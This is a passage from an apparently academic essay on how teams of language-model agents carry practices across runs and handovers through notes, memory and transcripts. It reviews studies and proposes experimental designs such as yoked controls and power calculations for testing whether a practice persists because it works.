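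In all ten worlds, the agents contacted many others at first and later concentrated on a few lasting partners. The researchers counted a pair as sustained after seven consecutive hours of contact. Of 37 measures of the worlds, 32 were stable by the researchers' criterion. Some pairs formed in several worlds, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would predict.

Each agent had the same persona in every run, so the weights weren't the only common cause. When Alisch and colleagues tried other models and sets of personas, pairs no longer re-formed more often than the agents' sociability predicted. A pattern that recurs reliably under one configuration can therefore disappear when the models or personas change.

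The agents' memories could have carried behaviour from one world to another if someone had transferred them. The researchers swapped accumulated memories between agents at saved checkpoints. Across 20 pairs, recipients moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's behaviour, slightly farther than after persona swaps. The memories were thus influential and portable in Cuadros and colleagues' sense.

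Reinvention can happen even when a system passes on records. In *Organon* (2026), agents improve candidate solutions to a problem, and each solution's report goes to the agents that develop it further. On one problem, five of ten attempts within a single line of descent repeated the same idea, so the system gave agents a list of edits already tried on a candidate's ancestors. The same idea then appeared in four "cousins" with different parents. It may have come from their common ancestor, but the list didn't include cousins' edits. The system eventually added a check for repetition across the whole run. On the OpenAI agents' message board, some agents apparently reinvented the mailbox while others copied it, so a count of mailboxes doesn't show how much of the convention was inherited.

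### What notes, transcripts and prompts lose

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, calls the inheritance of memory "Lamarckian" because acquired characteristics pass directly to successors without dilution. That may be true when a successor receives an exact copy of its predecessor's memory, but it often receives only a summary or a selection.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what is lost when agents rely on short notes. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, in which an agent scores from 0 to 5 marks per "life". The layout changes from life to life but the rules don't, so a rule is useful to a successor but a route is not. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters,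 which was enough space for the rules of any of the worlds.

All six models that Liu tested did worse in the chain. By its eighth life, the chain had reached only the level the single agent reached after about two and a half to four lives. To find the cause, Liu varied what the writer could see and what the next agent received. The table gives average marks in lives five to eight for gpt-6.1-sol, on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

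| What the next agent received | What the writer could see | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 300-character note | Previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| 300-character note | Previous note and full record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| Full record of earlier lives | No note written | 4.29 |
| Nothing new (one agent kept its history) | No note written | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm when its successor had the full record. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. Liu chose these ten worlds for their large losses, so the typical loss is smaller. Over all 56 worlds, the same model averaged 3.77 marks with ordinary notes, 4.16 when the note writer saw the full record, and 4.41 as a single agent.

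Liu also checked the notes fact by fact. If a note by gpt-6.1-sol stated a fact correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases. If a fact was missing, the next note supplied it in only 14% of cases. Writers repeated a wrong statement 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. Telling writers to record evidence or keep a structured ledger helped little. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters increased the chain's score on the ten worlds from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because writers then had room for raw observations.

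Settled advice, such as "post a claim before editing", should therefore survive many handovers, whether or not it is right. The evidence for it is easier to lose. If one team loses an edit and leaves this out of its notes, the next team can't connect that loss with one of its own. Later teams might keep posting claims without any record of whether this helps, because the feedback stopped at a handover. Cuadros and colleagues recommend marking outdated entries as superseded instead of erasing them, which at least preserves the record that earlier advice failed.

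Full transcripts preserve the evidence from the earlier run, but also every accident in it. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compares language-model agents with people on psychological tasks. Memory of past episodes made the agents use past outcomes more as people do, but also repeat earlier decisions more than people do. The share of behavioural measures within the human range fell from 53% without memory to between 34% and 47% with it. A team that inherits transcripts full of claims might therefore post claims only because its predecessors did.

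Transcripts can also change behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Shachi* (2025), researchers moved agents from two simulations, one social and one economic, to a test of cognitive biases without clearing their memories. Agents from the social simulation more strongly preferred immediate rewards and their own group. Agents from the economic simulation became more attached to things they already had. The researchers used only GPT-4o-mini and repeated the experiment three times.

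A developer may instead copy a team's advice into the standing instructions. Every later agent has it in context, so none needs to retrieve it. But the instruction will probably leave out the results that led to it, and it will keep the practice going after claims stop saving edits. Feedback can then change the practice only when the developer revises the prompt. Copying also passes on bad advice as easily as good advice. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-Next fixed sets of skills for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. The model succeeded 23% of the time with no skills, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones.

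Some systems alter a message as they store it. *Mesh Memory Protocol* (Xu, 2026), whose author's company offers the protocol, describes agents that evaluate each part of a colleague's message according to their own role and store only their own version of what they accept. When an agent restarts, it therefore inherits a role-specific interpretation. An architect might keep the advice to claim files while a tester drops it. The protocol also attaches a record of origins to each item, which helps an agent recognise when a colleague is repeating something the agent itself said earlier. An experimenter could use the same record to tell whether an agent inherited an idea or reinvented it.

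### Teams that keep memory across tasks

In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents work through 100 tasks each in coding, research and databases. Their memory system, LLMA-Mem, stores records of past tasks and periodically condenses similar successes into reusable procedures. It also tracks what each agent is good at. The researchers compared it with no memory and with two existing systems, MARBLE and A-Mem, using four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the results, and each task's score combined the quality of the result and of the team's communication.

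LLMA-Mem scored higher than no memory in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and area, by between 0.27 and 5.92 points. The exception was Qwen3-next-80B on research, which scored 49.54 with LLMA-Mem and 50.13 without memory. MARBLE did worse than no memory in seven combinations and A-Mem in six, so carrying memory forward did not always improve scores.

These scores are a poor measure of how much the teams had learned by the end. After each task, Wu and colleagues calculated the average score so far, and then they averaged those averages. The first task counts in all 100 averages and the last only in the final one, where it is one of 100 scores, so the first task has about 519 times the weight of the last. Half of the total weight falls on the first 19 tasks. A running total of gains is more informative here. DeepSeek-V3.2 finished the research tasks 321.8 points ahead of the same model without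 memory, or about 3.2 points per task.

Private memories worked better than shared ones in a further test on coding with Qwen3-32B-Instruct. Teams scored 49.43 when each agent had its own store, 48.62 when they shared one, and 46.92 with a mixture of both. Wu and colleagues suggest that a lesson from a debugger may not suit an agent that plans or checks the work. The gaps are small and come from one model in one area. Still, a team's practice might carry over through its agents' private memories, even if nothing passes through a shared record.

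Wang and colleagues tested what happens when agents save the guidance they write. Their agents went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agents on new tasks. Keeping guidance for later tasks, instead of discarding it after use, lowered final success in all four settings:

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
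|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, AlfWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, AlfWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

They also measured something close to heritability, but between rules rather than between runs. They flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. A rule's "parents" were the rules in context when the agent produced the records behind it. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged parent were flagged more often than rules without one. For a yes-or-no trait like this, the regression slope is the difference between those two rates, and the largest was 0.55, for Llama-4-Scout in AlfWorld.

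That figure may overstate inheritance, because agents may retrieve both a rule and its descendants on hard tasks, which would make both look harmful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of confounding but don't report how many rules were in each group.

### Newcomers within a single run

Inheritance can also happen before a group's run ends. Suppose the software keeps the notes file but replaces one of our four original agents every hour with a new one that has the same weights and an empty context. After four hours, all the original agents are gone. If the team still posts claims, the newcomers must have got the practice from the notes, from one another or from their weights.

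*Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) shows how an agent can continue earlier work after losing its context. The agents start each cycle with no memory of earlier ones, but they have shared storage and an inbox. At the start of the second cycle, one agent running the model Kimi inferred that there had been earlier work. It planned to look up its own name, list what was in storage and check for messages. It then considered replying to a message from the first cycle.

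Liu's chains are an extreme case of turnover, since every life has a new agent. The results with the full record suggest that a practice needn't deteriorate when members leave if newcomers can read enough of what happened. Similarly, the practice of signing on the OpenAI agents' message board continued after its first users were gone, because later agents found the old board.

We can measure heritability within a group's run by treating agents as the units and regressing each newcomer's rate of claims on the rate of the agents whose notes it read. If all the newcomers read the same file, there may be too little variation to estimate a slope, so an experimenter might divide the notes among several subgroups. As with separate runs, newcomers with the same weights might post claims without having inherited anything.

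The strict view's objection to functional explanation within a single run is weaker when new agents replace old ones during the run. Agents can differ in how often they post claims. Those whose edits survive may write more of the notes that newcomers read, and the newcomers may come to resemble them. Lewontin's three conditions can then hold among the agents within the group's run. If newcomers post claims because earlier claims saved edits, that benefit explains both why the old members kept the practice and why it spread to new ones.

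A "single run" can therefore mean an hour's work by one agent or a year's work by a team that replaces all its members every week. Wu and colleagues' teams completed one group run if their memory continued through all 100 tasks, even if the software cleared the agents' contexts after each task.

The boundary between runs can also be unclear. If a developer keeps the entire notes file overnight and starts four new agents in the morning, the group's run has continued with entirely new members. If the developer keeps only a 300-character summary, it is more natural to say that a second run has begun with some carry-over.

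## Testing whether an effect maintains a practice

Watching a team post claims all day doesn't show whether saved edits are the reason. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of social norms among language-model agents that play public goods games, makes a similar point about populations, which can behave alike even when they are in different states with different prospects of lasting. The study therefore removes possible mechanisms to see which ones matter.

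An experimenter can do the same with the four agents and their notes file. Three main alternatives to saved edits could explain why the agents keep posting claims. The agents may be following old advice still in the file, their weights may dispose them to post claims anyway, or they may be copying one another's claims regardless of what the claims achieve.

### Four interventions

The table shows what to expect from each intervention if a single explanation accounted for all the claims.

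| Intervention | Saved edits | Old advice | Habit from training | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the benefit, keep the notes | Claims decline | No change | No change | No change |
| Delete the notes, keep the benefit | Claims stop, but may return after losses | Claims stop | Claims return at once | Claims stop |
| Substitute another team's outcomes | Claims decline | No change | No change | No change |
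| Remove most of the claims, then wait | Slow return, only where edits collide | Fast return everywhere | Fast return everywhere | Slow return everywhere |

To remove the benefit, the experimenter could have the software start merging edits automatically, so that no edit is lost whether or not an agent claimed the file. The notes would still contain all their advice and old reports. If claims decline anyway, that text can't have been enough to sustain them. The experimenter shouldn't tell the agents about the merging, because an agent that knows its edits are safe may stop posting claims before it sees any results.

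A result in which claims don't decline is harder to interpret. If claims saved only an occasional edit, the agents may need many turns to notice a change. Models also differ in how readily they revise a norm. In the shared-resource simulations in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, DeepSeek-R1 quickly adjusted the level of effort in the norms it proposed, while GPT-4o left it almost unchanged.

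Deleting the notes tests whether the practice is a habit from training. The software also has to clear the agents' contexts and any saved records of their work, because, as Wang and colleagues suggested, agents may derive an old rule again from records that the rule shaped. If claims reappear before any edit has gone missing, the weights are probably producing them. If claims stop, we can rule out a habit that operates without any history.

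The weights might still favour claims once somebody has posted one. Critics of the naming game argued that its results were indistinguishable from the effects of leaked training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that populations favoured some names even when individual agents started without a preference. This is good evidence against a simple preference from training. But the bias appeared only once agents had histories, so deleting the histories would have hidden it.

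### Another team's outcomes

Removing the benefit changes the link between claims and results, but it also leaves less bad news in the notes, and agents might copy past behaviour more readily when things are going well. A yoked control keeps the amount of good and bad news the same.

The design comes from experiments on dogs that Schulz (2026) describes in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*. In each pair of dogs, one could switch off an electric shock by pushing a panel. The other got the same number of shocks, of the same length, but pushing its panel had no effect. A day later, the dogs that had controlled the shocks learned to escape by jumping over a low barrier, but most of their partners didn't.

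In our example, one team works normally, and the software gives its outcomes to a second team. If the first team's fifth edit disappears, the software deletes the second team's fifth edit. If the first team's edit survives, the software protects the second team's edit. Both teams' reports are then accurate, but only the first team's outcomes depend on its claims. Suppose each team makes 20 edits and claims half of them:

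| Edits that survive | Normal team | Yoked team, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with a claim | 9 | 7.5 |
| 10 without a claim | 6 | 7.5 |
| All 20 | 15 | 15 |

If agents copy claims regardless of their effect, claims should continue at the same rate in both teams. If claims hold steady in the normal team but decline in the yoked one, the agents must be responding to the link between claims and survival.

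Church objected to yoking because no two animals are alike. The shocks stop when the first animal responds, so their timing suits its habits better than the second animal's. Adding more pairs doesn't correct this bias. Schulz avoids it by using two identical copies of a model. Teams with the same weights and starting notes also avoid it.

But if identical teams do the same tasks in the same order, they may claim the same risky edits, and the first team's outcomes will then partly match the second team's claims. The experimenter could shuffle the outcomes, but that would break up any clusters in the real losses. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a better method for a different kind of feedback. Each agent receives a coherent stream of its own messages from one other episode, with the frequency of each message preserved. For the notes file, the outcomes could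 come from a team that did its tasks in a different order.

The software should also pass on only the bare outcomes. If the second team reads the first team's note that "claims work", it may post claims because it was told to.

### Disturbing the practice

Pettit's idea of resilience suggests watching what happens after a disturbance. Suppose the software deletes most of the claims, so that agents see one for only a fifth of recent edits. In the earlier model of upkeep, the practice settles at the same level with a benefit of g = 0.3 as with a disposition from training of b = 0.2, but it recovers faster with the disposition. Starting from 0.20, the share of edits with claims rises to 0.23 after one turn and 0.36 after five with the benefit, compared with 0.34 and 0.59 with the disposition. Old advice that every agent reads would have much the same effect as the disposition, because its influence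 doesn't depend on how many claims are left.

Copying would follow the same slow curve as the benefit, so the experimenter needs a second group of teams, whose files never overlap, to tell the two apart. Copying should restore claims in those teams too, but saved edits can't, because no edits there need saving.

### How many teams a test needs

Suppose an experimenter removes the benefit in half of the teams. In the model, with a loss rate d = 0.1, the share of edits with claims stays at 2/3 in the untouched teams. In the others it falls to 0.60 after one turn and 0.39 after five. If each team provides one yes-or-no observation, such as whether an agent posts a claim before the next edit, the number of teams needed in each arm is

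n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, z₂ is 0.84. The first factor is then about 7.85, so that

after one turn: n = 7.85 × (0.2222 + 0.2400) / 0.0667² ≈ 820
after five turns: n = 7.85 × (0.2222 + 0.2387) / 0.2730² ≈ 50.

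(Rounding 2/3 to 0.67 before the calculation would reduce the first figure to about 740, because the formula squares a small difference.) Four more turns therefore reduce the number of teams needed across both arms by more than 1,500.

A weak benefit is much harder to detect. With g = 0.05, claims fall to 0.44 after five turns, compared with 0.39 if there is no benefit. Detecting that difference takes about 1,550 teams per arm.

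These figures are correct only if the observations are independent, and edits by the same team aren't. If the correlation between any two of a team's edits is 0.3, ten edits carry only as much information as about 2.7 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.3)). Watching ten edits per team would therefore reduce the number of teams needed from 820 to about 300, not to 82.

A more precise measurement helps more. Schulz read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling answers, and treated each pair of copies as one observation. In one comparison, all eight pairs showed an effect in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, in an exact test. If a model's probabilities are available, an experimenter could similarly measure how likely an agent is to post a claim at a given moment.

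### The closest published experiments

Schulz's experiment comes closest to a complete test, though it concerns training rather than notes. Copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, played a game in which they answered A or B twice. They had already learned to answer B and then A. For the copy with control, this sequence earned a reward 90% of the time and any other sequence 10% of the time. The yoked copy received the same rewards as the first copy, whatever it answered. Both received a small penalty for starting with B.

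The copies with control gave the old answer in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while the yoked copies gave it in only 634. Both groups received the same rewards, so the old answer lasted only where giving it earned them. Schulz was mainly interested in the next stage, where the copies with control learned a new task faster, gaining 4.02 percentage points more on average than their yoked twins. But the weights changed throughout, and Schulz cleared the prompt before the new task, which removed the one channel that matters for agents with fixed weights.

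For those agents, the nearest test is by Zhao and colleagues, who removed or altered stored experience. They either deleted a section of memory or emptied it but kept its heading, and comparing the two separates the effect of the content from the effect of the format. They also shuffled the steps within records of past attempts. Agents relied more on full records than on short lessons, and this held for six Qwen3 models of increasing size and for newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they did not include a control that removed the benefit. They also measured task performance, while a test of maintenance has to measure whether a particular practice continues.

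*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) describes a test that removes only the feedback on earlier attempts. This lowered Olmo-3-7B-Instruct's average accuracy by 0.46 percentage points. With Qwen3-8B, removing the feedback did more harm than removing the model's last response. The importance of feedback can therefore vary greatly between models. This test, too, measures task success and leaves the real payoffs unchanged.

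*MetaShare* (2026), a system in which agents share records of failed changes, has a control that is close to yoking. The records keep their heading, number and format, but each description of a change is paired with the outcome of a different change. If performance drops, the agents must have been using the link between changes and outcomes. To test maintenance, an experimenter would also have to follow one practice over many turns and see whether it fades when the link is broken.

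Adding agents that always use a rival name to the naming game is also like the disturbance in these tests, and shortening each agent's history in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment is like deleting part of the notes. The versions described earlier had no yoked group, so they can't be used to separate a response to points from imitation.

Observational studies are weaker still. Two examples come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) compares agents' later posts with their earlier successes and failures, and finds that the later posts were no closer to the upvoted ones than a random baseline would predict. *MoltNet* (2026), which covers 148,000 agents over a month, reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes. Both could be right, since an agent might write more without changing what it writes about. But the researchers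 didn't control the upvotes, so a popular topic could have brought an agent both more upvotes and more to reply to.

### Collective agency without a feedback loop

If claims pass all four tests, we know that the team posts them because they save edits. We don't yet know whether saving edits is a goal of the team. Some researchers study questions about goals without asking how a practice persists.

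Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ascribe collective agency to a group when its behavior can be predicted by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They use causal games, models of cause and effect in which some variables are decisions, and also represent the policy behind each decision. A policy-maker counts as an agent with a certain utility if, in every situation, it chooses a policy that is rational for that utility. Usually this means the policy is a best response, one that gives the highest expected utility when everything else stays the same.

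This definition would be too easy to satisfy on its own, because even a stone maximises a utility that is the same whatever happens. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations.

A group is a collective agent if a simpler model, with one agent in place of several, gives the right predictions under intervention. Let y be an intervention on the detailed model, ω the rule that translates interventions into the simple model, and τ the rule that translates outcomes. The condition is

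P(τ(outcomes) in the detailed model after y) = P(outcomes in the simple model after ω(y)).

In other words, we get the same answer whether we intervene on the members and then summarise the result, or summarise first and then intervene on the group. In one of their examples, the actor in a learning system maximises a score from a critic, which is trained only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part maximises reward, but a model with a single reward-maximising agent predicts what the two do together.

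Their experiment simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. Interventions such as a tax lowered individual citizens' preference for pollution. The researchers trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in whole countries' preferences, and then predicted pollution as if each country were one agent. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels seen without an intervention.

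| Voting method | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile, then picks the level with the highest total utility. In this simulation, a country that uses it is exactly equivalent to one agent, so the 95.0% result is mainly evidence that the network can learn the translation. The result for median voting is more informative because nothing guaranteed it. The poor result for random dictators is ambiguous, because choosing one citizen by chance makes pollution hard to predict with any model, whether or not the country resembles an agent.

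Sharing a goal is not enough for collective agency. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each get 1 if both choose option 0, 2 if both choose option 1, and nothing if they differ. If each agent best-responds to the other, they can get stuck on option 0, since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would pick option 1 for each. Similarly, our four agents could keep using claims when taking turns would save more edits, even if all four want to save as many as possible.

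The researchers also prove that, roughly, a group can't be a non-trivial collective agent if no member's policy responds to changes in the rest of the system and the simple model preserves every difference in what the group responds to. When weights are fixed, whether an agent's policy can respond depends on how "policy" is defined. It can respond if the policy is what the agent tends to do after reading today's notes, but not if it is the agent's entire mapping from contexts to outputs, because the weights fix that mapping.

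The framework describes groups that have reached an equilibrium, regardless of how they reached it. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't naturally represent learning over time. They suggest applying the framework to language-model agents with shared memory, but a positive result would not show whether past benefits sustain the agents' behavior.

### Synergy between agents

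Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks when a group is more than a collection of individuals and measures this with information theory. Synergy is information that several sources provide together but not separately. For example, someone who sees one of two tossed coins learns nothing about whether they match until they see the other.

In Riedl's game, ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so some agents need to adjust differently from others.

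The main experiment used GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. In one condition, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as an engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what others might guess.

One measure looks at pairs of agents. It divides what their current guesses predict about their next guesses into four parts:

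total information = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + shared + synergistic.

Another measure looks at the whole group. If V is the group's error and X₁ to X₁₀ are the individual guesses, adjusted for the target, then

S = I(V now; V next round) − [I(X₁ now; V next round) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next round)],

where I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. A positive S means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the separate guesses do in total.

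Riedl compared these measures with shuffled data. Swapping guesses between agents within a round removed stable individual roles, while rearranging guesses in time disrupted coordination from round to round. About 32% of groups showed significant synergy between pairs. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, although the combined tests were highly significant.

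The instruction to think about others made a clearer difference on another measure, how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error. After correction for bias, this measure was close to zero in the other two conditions and clearly positive with the instruction (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). But groups given the instruction didn't succeed significantly more often. Riedl estimated that the instruction raised success by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 7 points (p = 0.053). Synergy predicted success only in combination with shared information, which Riedl interprets to mean that agents need to complement one another while pursuing the same target.

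The prompts clearly changed how the agents coordinated. The experiment doesn't show whether that coordination persisted because it worked, since Riedl never removed the feedback or gave one group another group's results. The measures also can't identify a group's goal, because they calculate the group's error from a target the researcher chose. Riedl notes that synergy can arise in very simple systems and isn't evidence of sophisticated thought.

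### Whether goals depend on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their examples is a mouse that moves towards cheese in a maze. Its goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each description may predict its movements equally well. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding it, and a wandering mouse looks the same as a searching one. With two mice that respond to each other, the calculations can quickly become unmanageable.

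We could likewise describe the four agents as trying to save edits, finish the program or keep the tests passing. Further interventions can rule out some of these descriptions. If the agents let an edit disappear when losing it makes a test pass, saving edits isn't their overriding goal. But several descriptions that predict the same behaviour will usually remain.

Functions have a version of this problem, because the experimenter has to choose which effect to remove. Claiming files prevents lost edits, but it also leaves a record of who worked on each file, and that record might be what sustains the practice. An experimenter can check by preventing lost edits by other means in some teams and hiding the names in others. Once we have specified an effect and a practice, whether removing the effect reduces the practice doesn't depend on which goals we ascribe to the team.

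### Functions without goals and goals without functions

In the earlier example, a team copies stored records while its software silently deletes those that led to lost edits. Saving edits is the function of the team's claims. If the software blocked all claims but let agents work in separate copies of the code, the team would go on losing edits, because it has no records of agents using separate copies to imitate. Treating the team as a single agent that wants to save edits would wrongly predict that it switches to separate copies.

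Over several weeks, an agent might happen to use a separate copy, and the pruning might then favour that practice. An observer who checked only monthly might find it useful to describe the team and its software together as trying to save edits. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument applies here because whether the system appears to have a goal depends partly on the timescale of the model.

Another team might have the goal without the feedback. Each morning, its agents simulate several ways of working on that day's tasks and choose the one with the fewest expected losses. They choose claims five days in a row because the tasks are similar, then switch to separate copies on the sixth, when the tasks change. Treating this team as one agent that minimises losses predicts all six choices. But the agents never look at how the previous day went, so replacing their outcomes with another team's would not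 change their choices. The claims serve the team's goal, and Cohen could explain them by the fact that they would save edits. Elster's feedback condition fails because the edits that claims saved on Monday are not part of the reason the team posts claims on Tuesday.
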